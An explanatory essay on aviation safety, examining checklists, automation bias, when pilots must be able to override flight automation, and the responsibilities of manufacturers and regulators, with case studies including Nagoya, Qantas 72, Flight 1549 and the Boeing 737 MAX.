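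More worryingly, crews corrected or even mentioned only 18 per cent of the deviations, and only 14 per cent of those involving checklists. Pilots skipped the flow 48 times, and the crew caught this just once. Many of the deviations were too trivial to argue about, and a pilot who points out every one will soon make the cockpit tense, but that cannot explain why rank made such a difference. Monitoring captains caught 27.9 per cent of the other pilot's deviations, whereas first officers in the same role caught only 12.1 per cent. Captains may notice more because they have more experience. However, Dismukes and Berman conclude that airlines need to encourage first officers to speak up, which suggests that first officers often lack authority.

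Each flight in the study had only one observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things. Berman judged whether pilots were looking at an instrument by the direction of their heads, and he usually couldn't tell a slip from a deliberate shortcut. The totals are therefore rough, but the gap between captains and first officers is large enough to take seriously.

Dismukes and Berman also describe an accident in which running the checklist did not help. In August 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with the cabin pressurisation switched to manual, apparently after maintenance. They missed the setting while preparing the aircraft and again on two checklists. As the aircraft climbed, they mistook the pressurisation alarm for a different one and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died. Unlike the Detroit crew, the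 Helios crew had run their checklists, so a rule that only requires pilots to do so would not have saved them.

### Electronic checklists and the simulated engine fire

An electronic checklist can prevent some of these errors. On the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, sensors detect whether the crew has completed certain items, and the display shows which items remain. Boorman (2001), who worked on the system at Boeing, lists the paper-checklist errors it prevents, such as skipping an item or losing one's place. The system does not prevent a crew from omitting an entire list, as the Detroit crew did.

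NASA researchers suspected early on that electronic checklists would also bring new errors. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared two electronic versions with a paper one in a flight simulator. One electronic version required the pilot to acknowledge each item, even if the sensors had already confirmed it. The other marked items complete without involving the pilot. Twelve airline crews each flew a routine trip of four short flights.

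The best-known result comes from a simulated engine emergency in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992). Crews take off in a twin-engined aircraft after a warning about birds. The fire light for the left engine comes on briefly and goes out. An "engine fire" message appears, and the electronic checklist opens by itself at the steps for shutting down that engine. The result is usually reported as 75 per cent of crews with the automated checklist following its wrong advice, against 25 per cent of those with a traditional one.

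Accounts of this scenario often misreport what was wrong with the advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), for example, write in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. In Mosier's later account, the fire warning and the checklist both referred to the left engine. That engine faltered and then recovered, while the right one was deteriorating rapidly and was probably more badly damaged. The electronic aids did not show the right engine's problems, but its ordinary instruments did. A crew that followed the checklist would have shut down the better engine and relied on the worse one to get home.

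The steps were correct for a fire in the left engine. But the checklist only helped the crew with how to shut down an engine, when the difficult question was which engine to rely on. By opening automatically, it made that question easy to overlook and drew their attention away from the information they needed, which was on the panel in front of them.

The percentages may come from very small groups. If the crews were the twelve that Degani and Palmer tested, split equally among the three lists, each group had four crews, and the famous result would be three crews against one, which could easily be chance. Mosier and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from their simulation than the percentages alone would support. They warned against any method that makes a procedure more automatic, including performing it from memory, because such methods discourage crews from gathering information.

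### Automation bias

Later experiments with more people provide better evidence. "Automation bias" is researchers' term for the tendency to follow an automated cue despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also include failures to act because the automation gave no prompt. They attribute both errors to using the automation as a shortcut instead of looking for information.

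The psychologist Linda Skitka tested this with 80 students, who tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that these students knew the computer could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six.

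| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, of six | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the computer did better overall, so the results don't show that they should have worked without it. But they did much worse on the events it missed, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six of its wrong directions.

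The students underestimated the computer's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent on average when it was about 94 per cent. They seem to have stopped checking because checking takes effort, not because they trusted the computer too much. This supports the explanation that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues give. However, the students had little at stake and far less training than airline pilots.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two morally different forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, a person follows the automation without checking other easily available evidence. In the strong form, she sees contrary evidence and follows the automation anyway. They associate this with excessive deference, which interferes with her duty to use her own judgement. They also hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias.

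A captain in the simulated engine fire who never looked at the right engine's instruments would be an example of the weak form. It may be fair to call her negligent, but that would not settle whether the designers had done their job. They could have shown both engines side by side before the first step of the shutdown. A design that makes most competent crews negligent has not, in any useful sense, made it possible for them to do the task safely.

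Telling people they are accountable appears to do little. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### A checklist nobody could finish

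On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls and First Officer Jeffrey Skiles began the checklist for the failure of both engines. About three and a half minutes after the birds struck, Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

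The checklist was for aircraft above 20,000 feet, where a crew can glide for many minutes and try repeatedly to restart the engines. The NTSB found that Skiles had time for only about a third of it. The crew never reached the items for landing on water, including a switch that closes valves and other openings below the waterline.

The pilots did what they ought to have done. Nobody can have a duty to finish a checklist when the flight will end first, and the guidance that PRISM quotes lets a crew use its own judgement where the procedures do not fit. Sullenberger did so within seconds by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, well before it came up on the list. This kept the flight-control computers fully powered.

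It is less clear whether the people who wrote the checklist breached a duty. In their defence, losing both engines is extremely rare, and an aircraft spends most of its time at high altitude. But birds mostly fly low, and anyone who asked what could destroy both engines at once would have thought of a flock of birds and realised that the crew would then be close to the ground. Van den Hoven's rule that effort should be in proportion to the expected harm also suggests that they should have written a shorter list, since an airliner carries well over a hundred people and such a list takes little effort to write. On balance, Airbus and the airlines that adopted the list seem to have fallen slightly short of their duty. The case against them would be far stronger if they had left the list unchanged after the NTSB recommended one for low altitude.

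The pilots at Detroit had the conditions they needed for their main task but failed to do it. The pilots over New York succeeded even though an important condition was missing, so their success does not show that the people who wrote the checklist had met their meta-task responsibility.

### Do checklists replace judgement?

Some pilots and philosophers worry that people who get used to following lists will stop thinking for themselves. The engine-fire study and the crew that answers "set" without looking both give this worry some support. The usual reply is that pilots who don't have to remember routine steps can give more attention to the decisions that need it.

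Flight 1549 illustrates the reply well. Skiles worked through the restart procedure while Sullenberger decided where to land, and neither had to recall a long sequence of switches. But freed attention does not always go where it is needed. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the computer tracked the target no better than the others and felt that they were working just as hard. Her computer was a monitoring aid, not a checklist, so this result doesn't refute the reply.

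The two sides may also have different kinds of judgement in mind. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, contrasts early pilots, who judged heights and distances by looking outside, with modern ones, who mostly have to check whether their instruments agree. She gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. The number looked right, and the pilots could have caught the mistake only by comparing it with the mode.

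A checklist item that makes the pilot read out both the number and the mode encourages that kind of comparison, while "Descent: set" discourages it. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend building this kind of friction into automated systems, so that users have to stop and reflect before they accept a recommendation. Flight crews already do this for some irreversible steps. Before shutting down an engine, for example, both pilots commonly confirm that they have the correct lever.

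Friction takes time, and a crew with three and a half minutes cannot reflect on every item. Friction makes the most sense where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and where the crew could plausibly be on the wrong list. For the many items that require no judgment, such as whether the doors are closed, a pilot loses nothing important by just following the list.

### With one pilot on the flight deck

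Challenge and response takes two people, but airline crews once had three. Hazlehurst (2003) studied how three-person crews ran the checklist before take-off on the Boeing 727. Besides calculating and reading out data, the flight engineer took part in the checklist in a way that helped the crew cope with interruptions and keep several tasks going at once. When manufacturers designed the flight engineer out of the cockpit, they replaced his calculations more deliberately than they replaced this help.

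Some manufacturers and airlines now want to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests ("extended minimum-crew operations"), or to have only one pilot for the whole flight ("single-pilot operations"). In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded from a research project that nobody could adequately show that extended minimum-crew operations in present cockpits are as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included that the lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, that the resting pilot might be groggy after waking, and that the two could not cross-check each other while one rested.

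A lone pilot could read each challenge aloud and answer it herself, but she would probably see what she expected to see both times. A computer could check some items instead, since sensors can confirm the position of the flaps more reliably than a tired colleague can. Sensors are less useful for checking whether the crew has chosen the right list, and a computer that opened the wrong list could not be relied on to catch the error.

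Supporters of smaller crews can point to an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which compared pairs of people with individuals working alone. The pairs were just as likely to miss events the automation had not announced and to follow it when it was wrong. Training about automation bias reduced only the second kind of error. A second pilot may therefore protect less against bad automation than we hope.

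That is only one of a second pilot's jobs. Dismukes and Berman found that crews caught or discussed 14 of 18 wrong settings on the autopilot's control panel and 32 of 62 mistakes in configuring the aircraft's systems, a far higher share than of the trivial deviations. Pilots sometimes catch their own mistakes, so a lone pilot would not miss all of these. A colleague can also take over from a pilot who collapses, and can share the work in an emergency, as on Flight 1549, which needed one pilot to fly and another to read the checklist. That example counts against single-pilot operations in particular, since under extended minimum-crew operations both pilots would still have been in their seats so soon after take-off.

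An airline that removes the second pilot takes away help the remaining pilot relied on, so it owes her a replacement for each thing her colleague did. If the replacement is a computer, she also has to be able to tell when it has stopped working. At Detroit the alarm had no power, and nothing in the cockpit alerted the pilots to the failure.

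## When must pilots be able to override the automation?

A pilot who can tell that a computer has failed, or is steering the aircraft the wrong way, must also be able to take back control. Every airliner's autopilot has a button for this, but it only helps a pilot who knows she needs to press it.

### The parts of an override

To override the automation successfully, a pilot must:

1. know what it is doing;
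2. know that this is wrong;
3. have the authority to intervene;
4. have a control that works;
5. have the time and the skill to use that control and to fly the aircraft afterwards.

She needs all five, so small weaknesses add up. If each were present in 95 out of 100 emergencies, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about 77. In practice they depend on each other. For example, a pilot who has lost track of what the autopilot is doing will probably be slower to notice a mistake, which leaves her less time to correct it.

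Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for NASA, derived most of these requirements from one assumption, that the pilot will continue to bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A pilot who is responsible for the flight must be in command of it.
2. To command effectively, she must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that do.
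3. To be involved, she must be informed.
4. Some of what she needs to know concerns the automation, so she must be able to monitor it.
5. She can monitor it only if it is predictable, because otherwise she could not recognise abnormal behaviour.

Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilot, since pilots make mistakes too, and that each must have information about what the other is trying to do.

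This argument starts from a task and works back to the conditions for doing it, so it is an argument for meta-task responsibility, though Billings doesn't use the term. The second step is the most debatable, because a pilot could in principle sit back and stay ready to intervene, as a lifeguard does. Billings's reason for keeping her busy is practical. He thinks some accidents happened partly because the pilots had become too remote from what the machine was doing.

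The list of principles does not mention a working control, but Billings covers it in a separate guideline against "insubordinate" automation. His example is a type of engine controller that cut an engine to idle power if it detected the engine turning too fast. It did so even if no other engine was running, and the pilots could not turn the feature off.

### Responsibility, authority and ability

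Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break the flight rules as far as necessary to deal with it. The European rules of the air also give her final authority over the aircraft while she is in command. But these rules determine only which person decides. She may have the legal right to make a very steep turn to avoid a collision, but the aircraft's software may prevent it.

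Flemisch and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation*, proposed a rule for such cases. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a paper that van den Hoven co-wrote, extend it to artificial intelligence. We can write it as:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and should have authority only over what she is able to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that final authority alone is not enough. A driver may be entitled to take over from a self-driving car at any moment, but she may be unable to do it well if she has stopped following the traffic.

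The rule allows designers to limit a pilot's authority. Ability may exceed authority, as it does for a co-pilot who flies as well as her captain but has to follow the captain's orders. But if designers reduce a pilot's authority, her responsibility has to shrink as well. Suppose the software prevents turns steeper than a certain angle, and two aircraft collide because one could not turn more steeply. That aircraft's captain is not responsible for failing to make the steeper turn. The manufacturer has to answer for the limit, even though under the law the captain is still "directly responsible" for the flight.

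### The autopilot at Nagoya

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya in Japan. The A300 was an older type than the fly-by-wire A320. Its pilots raised and lowered the nose with a control column, which moved the elevator, a hinged panel on the tail. The elevator was attached to the stabiliser, a small horizontal wing that could also tilt. The autopilot tilted the stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft, so that it would hold its path without constant pressure on the elevator. The stabiliser was about three times the size of the elevator and could overpower it.

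The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a study of the accident, gives the sequence:

1. The co-pilot, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered a lever at about 1,000 feet that starts a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away to try again. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path.
2. The captain noticed, and told him to cancel the go-around and descend to the path.
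3. The co-pilot switched on the autopilot, which started to fly the go-around.
4. He pushed the column forward to descend. The autopilot tilted the stabiliser the other way until it reached its limit.
5. He tried the electric trim switch, but it did not work while the autopilot was on.
6. After about 30 seconds of this, the crew disconnected the autopilot. The stabiliser stayed where it was.
7. The aircraft slowed down, and an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust. As the engines hung below the wings, this pushed the nose up further.
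8. The captain took over, found that he could not get the nose down, and decided to go around after all. With still more thrust, the nose rose to about 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

The accident killed 264 of the 271 people on board. The table compares what the pilots needed with what they had.

| What a pilot needs | Billings's requirement | What the crew had |
|---|---|---|
| To know what the automation is doing | Informed and able to monitor | The captain knew about the go-around lever. The stabiliser's position was outside their forward view and hard to read in the dark, and the sound that signals trim movement was off because the autopilot was on |
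| To know that it is wrong | Predictable automation | They did not understand that pushing the column would make the autopilot trim against them |
| Authority | In command | They had it |
| A control that works | No "insubordinate" automation | The disconnect button worked, and so did a wheel for trimming by hand. Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot |
| Time and skill | Involved | About 30 seconds at first, and very little after the captain took over |

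The pilots therefore had two working controls but used neither in time. They relied on a third, pushing the column, which in most modes disconnected the autopilot if the force exceeded 15 kilograms. In the landing and go-around modes, pushing moved the elevator but left the autopilot on, however hard the pilot pushed. Airbus had explained in the manual that this arrangement was meant to protect pilots if the autopilot malfunctioned. It had also warned that the autopilot would trim against their push, which could be dangerous in those two modes.

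The manual also told crews to disconnect the autopilot if they suspected a problem, and not to fight it. The crew did neither until it was too late, and Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), listed their misjudgements and poor coordination among twelve causes. But they were not the first crew to make this mistake:

- In 1985, pilots of an A300 pushed against the autopilot to keep descending, and the nose later rose to 24 degrees.
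- In 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki triggered the same lever by accident. The nose rose to over 35 degrees before he recovered with the trim wheel.
- In 1991, an Airbus A310 near Moscow pitched up until it was almost vertical and slowed to 30 knots. It went through four cycles of climbing and stalling before the crew regained control.

When four crews react to an autopilot in the same way, its design is a better explanation than carelessness. Pilots naturally push the nose down when it rises unexpectedly.

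In June 1993, Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed with more than 15 kilograms of force during a go-around above 400 feet. The struggle at Nagoya took place above that height, so the modification would very probably have prevented the accident. But Airbus classed it as "recommended", not "mandatory", and China Airlines decided not to install it until the computers needed repair. A week after the crash, the Taiwanese authorities ordered the airline to complete the work promptly, and it finished in about four months.

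The airline made a poor decision with poor information. According to the FAA's study, Airbus had sent operators a summary of the earlier incidents without enough technical detail for them to understand the danger. Airbus knew about all three incidents, and after the one near Moscow it had ample reason to insist on the change. The French authorities could have made the change compulsory but did not until August 1994. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed both failures among the causes of the accident. It also asked Airbus and the French authorities to review the design itself, because training can only partly prepare people to handle rarely used functions in an emergency.

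### What the rules require now

Later rules made much of this a legal duty for manufacturers. The US autopilot rule, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), took its present form in 2006. Each pilot must have a button on the control column, or its equivalent, that quickly disconnects the autopilot. Displays must show which mode is on, and a switch's position does not count as showing it. A light and a sound must warn the crew when the autopilot disconnects. Above all, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies force to override it. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the FAA developed the rule with EASA so that American and European requirements would match.

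A broader rule, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, which the United States adopted in 2013, covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and the crew must be able to intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". Europe had adopted almost the same text in 2007. EASA prints it with detailed guidance after *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Under that guidance, displays should let pilots see what the automation is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. EASA also acknowledges there that authorities used to accept designs known to cause errors because they expected training to make up for them. The caution in the A300 manual shows the problem with that approach.

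These rules leave room for disagreement about what counts as a hazard. In December 2014, lightning struck a Saab 2000 near Shetland, and its pilots wrongly thought the autopilot had disconnected. The captain pulled the nose up while the autopilot trimmed it down, and the aircraft dived to within 1,100 feet of the sea before climbing again. *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO*, a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the incident and the regulators' replies. The AAIB wanted the guidance to require that any autopilot disconnect automatically when a pilot applies significant force. EASA revised its guidance in December 2020, but still allows a manufacturer to provide a suitable alert and a crew procedure instead. It argues that some autopilots have no force sensors, and that the manufacturer has to prove that the alert comes early enough.

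The AAIB rejected this because alerts and procedures had failed against the Shetland crew's instinctive reactions. The AAIB has the better argument, at least for new aircraft. A pilot who pulls hard on the column clearly wants control and may have no attention left for another alert. The FAA fairly noted in 2017 that automatic disconnection may not be feasible in modified versions of older types. By 2024, however, it had told the AAIB that it was adopting the recommendation in the final version of its guidance.

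### When the protection itself goes wrong

A pilot can disconnect an autopilot, but the flight-control computers of a fly-by-wire aircraft keep working when she flies by hand, and she has no simple button to switch them off. EASA's guidance on automation behaviour leaves these systems to other parts of its code because they normally need little or no attention from the crew. On 7 October 2008, however, the crew of Qantas Flight 72 had to give them a great deal of attention.

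Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's accident investigators, explains that one of three units that supply flight data began sending false values, including some for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to the false data by pushing the nose down.

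The captain pulled back on his sidestick almost as far as it would go, but nothing happened, he told AIN (2017). The dive threw people without seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less violently.

The engineers had planned for false data. The computers compared three measurements of the angle of attack, and if one of the two normally used differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless a second false value arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. Reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had not revealed this possibility.

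A switch to turn the computers off would not have let the captain prevent the first dive. The first command lasted less than two seconds, and nobody could have noticed it, understood it and reached for a switch in that time. A switch might have prevented the second dive, if the crew had known which computers to distrust, but only the engineers could have protected the passengers from the first. Designers cannot meet their duty by providing an override when a failure leaves no time to use it.

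This doesn't prove that the designers were negligent. The ATSB found that the fault had affected a flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within the limits the authorities allowed for an event of this severity. After Airbus learned of the fault, it gave crews a procedure for the same failure and redesigned the software.

### Limits a pilot can push through

Airbus's envelope protection normally sets hard limits. On an A320 with all its systems working, the pilot cannot bank more than 67 degrees or raise the angle of attack beyond a set maximum, however far she moves the stick. If enough sensors or computers fail, the software drops some of these protections. Boeing has traditionally preferred soft limits. On its fly-by-wire 777, the controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a determined pilot can push through. (The 737 MAX broke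 with this tradition, with software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.)

Billings preferred soft limits, and thought that designers should not take away the pilot's power to exceed a limit "without truly compelling reasons". He noted several cases in which pilots had exceeded the forces their aircraft was certified for, and nearly all of these aircraft survived, though with damage. Hard limits would have prevented those manoeuvres. He also mentioned a crew that avoided a collision by suddenly banking 50 degrees, but this does not count against Airbus, whose limit is well above that. The other cases are more relevant, though some of those crews might never have needed such a violent recovery if a hard limit had kept them out of trouble.

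The case for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot act quickly. If a mountain appears ahead, she can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage. With a soft limit, she has to judge how hard to pull, and she may stall the aircraft if she pulls too hard. Sullenberger used this protection over the Hudson, when he held the stick fully back without stalling. But the same software weakened his last command to raise the nose, so the aircraft may have hit the water harder than necessary.

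Accident statistics are evidence for envelope protection in general, but they don't settle whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus's published figures show far fewer loss-of-control accidents in the newest generation of airliners than in the one before, but the newest generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits.

### Pilots who are unconscious or mean harm

Some limits are for pilots who can't or won't act safely. In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighters with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot still hasn't reacted at almost the last moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. Its designers ranked their aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. Because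 of this ranking, the system waits so long to act, and a pilot who is awake can override it.

The system is a good model for a limit because it takes over mainly when the pilot has lost the ability to fly. Under the rule that authority should not exceed ability, an unconscious pilot has no authority for the system to infringe.

The co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 was fully able to fly. On 24 March 2015, on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, he waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The Airbus A320 hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. Envelope protection did not prevent the descent because its speed and angle were well within safe limits. The captain had the authority, skill and time to stop the descent, but he could not get through the cockpit door, which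 airlines had strengthened to keep hijackers out.

The certification rules do not require manufacturers to plan for a pilot who intends harm. The American rule on crew errors exempts errors resulting from malicious intent, and the European one assumes that the crew is "acting in good faith". A stricter limit would hardly have violated the co-pilot's authority. A pilot has authority in order to get the passengers safely to their destination, so he has no claim to it when he is trying to kill them.

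The difficulty is that such a limit would also bind every other pilot. The co-pilot could have overridden a system like the F-16's. A system that could stop him would have to override the pilot, and it would then have to be right on every flight. It would have to let airliners descend to land, but if it allowed this only at runways, it might have obstructed Sullenberger as he headed for the river. A second person in the cockpit is a less drastic safeguard, because that person can at least open the door. EASA recommended this within days of the crash, and later let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments.

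### Pilots who have lost practice

A pilot must also be able to fly well after she overrides the automation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

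Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that the physical skills fade too. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But Casner and colleagues tested only 16 pilots, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss of physical skill.

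For overrides, the loss of thinking skills is more worrying. A pilot who flies a little less smoothly will usually still land safely, but one who cannot recognise a failed instrument may never realise that she should take over, or may take over and make things worse. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the software dropped its protection against stalling, which gave the crew full authority when they were poorly prepared to use it. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. The crew never regained control, and all 228 people on board died.

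Pilots' ability depends partly on their employers. An airline that tells its pilots to use the autopilot almost all the time, and gives them little practice without it, has caused some of the decline in their skills. It owes them that practice before designers treat the decline as a reason to reduce their authority. In 2022 the FAA advised airlines to give their pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand.

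### When is a limit justified?

The captain's negative task responsibility is to see to it that the flight harms nobody, and the people who design her aircraft must make this possible. An automatic limit that prevents stalls can help her, because no part of her task requires stalling an airliner. But a limit can also harm the passengers if it acts on false data or blocks a manoeuvre that would have saved them.

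An invented example shows how to weigh these risks. Suppose that without any limit, pilots would fatally stall an aircraft ten times in a certain number of flights. A hard limit prevents nine of these accidents. A soft limit prevents seven, because some pilots push through it by mistake. Over the same flights, false data triggers either limit three times, and each time the aircraft will crash unless the pilot overrides the limit. With the soft limit, pilots do so twice.

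| | No limit | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes from stalls | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Crashes from false data | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Both limits are much better than none, and they do equally well. If better sensors eliminated the false data, the hard limit would be clearly better, with one crash to the soft limit's three. If false data were twice as common, the soft limit would be better, with five crashes to the hard limit's seven. So the dispute between the two traditions is largely about how reliable the data is and how well pilots can tell when it is wrong, and the answer need not be the same for every limit.

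If the totals are close, the soft limit is preferable because it lets the pilot respond to situations that nobody considered in the estimates. A hard limit is justified when it prevents clearly more harm to the passengers than a soft one would, even counting the harm from its own failures, and still allows any manoeuvre they might plausibly need. The manufacturer must also tell pilots how the limit works and accept responsibility for what it stops them from doing.

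A pilot should also be able to override the automation when its data is bad. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the co-pilot stopped the descent, and the crew then had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level. After consulting technicians on the ground, they switched off one of the air-data units, which disabled the protection that was pushing the nose down, and landed safely in Munich. About a month later, EASA ordered airlines to give A320-family crews a procedure so they could switch off the units themselves.

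## What did those who built and approved the Boeing 737 MAX owe its pilots?

The Lufthansa crew who left Bilbao had time to consult technicians on the ground. Four years later, two crews on the Boeing 737 MAX faced a similar fault minutes after take-off. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Each time, false readings from one sensor led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

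### How MCAS worked

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that in tests, the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter this. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the purpose was to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Similar handling was also worth money, because pilots who already flew the 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course.

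MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small tail wing that had also overpowered the crew at Nagoya. It worked as follows:

1. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
3. If the angle was too high, it tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
4. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
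5. If the pilot used the trim switches and the sensor still showed a high angle, it waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the fourth step never happened. Each push could move the stabiliser by up to about 2.5 degrees, but the total had no separate limit. A pilot who undid only half of each full push would be 1.25 degrees further out of trim after each one, or five degrees after four pushes.

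Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds, with a limit of 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit. This made MCAS far more powerful just after take-off, when a crew has little height to spare.

### Three flights with a false reading

The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta. Mechanics had just fitted a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain's control column, which shakes to warn of a stall, shook from liftoff until the end of the flight. His speed and height displays disagreed with the co-pilot's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches and continued to Jakarta. There he reported the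 disagreeing displays but not the shaking column or the cutout switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

That crew got the same warnings the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain countered it with the switches on his control wheel. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. But the nose was still too heavy, so they had to keep pulling on their columns, and they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. About half a minute before the crash, they apparently switched the electric trim back on. They briefly trimmed the nose up twice, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it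 down for the last time.

| What a pilot could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pull the column back | This raised the nose, but it no longer stopped the automatic trim, as it would have on earlier 737s |
| Use the trim switches on the control wheel | MCAS stopped and the stabiliser moved back, but MCAS could start again after five seconds |
| Extend the flaps | MCAS stayed off while they were out |
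| Use the cutout switches | MCAS stopped for good, but the pilots' own electric trim stopped too |
| Turn the trim wheel by hand | The stabiliser moved, if the pilots were strong enough |

Boeing changed the control column so that pulling back would not switch off MCAS, because a pilot may be pulling back near a stall, when MCAS was meant to help. But nobody explained this to pilots who had learned on older 737s that pulling back would stop a runaway stabiliser.

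### Knowledge

Neither the pilots' manual nor the computer course described MCAS. The final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists the missing guidance among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. One of its technical pilots asked the FAA for permission to do this in 2016, and the FAA agreed. The FAA's training officials believed that MCAS worked only in rare manoeuvres at high speed, and Boeing did not tell them it had been changed to work at lower speeds too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by staff of the committee's Democratic majority, points to a financial motive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if the airline's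 pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

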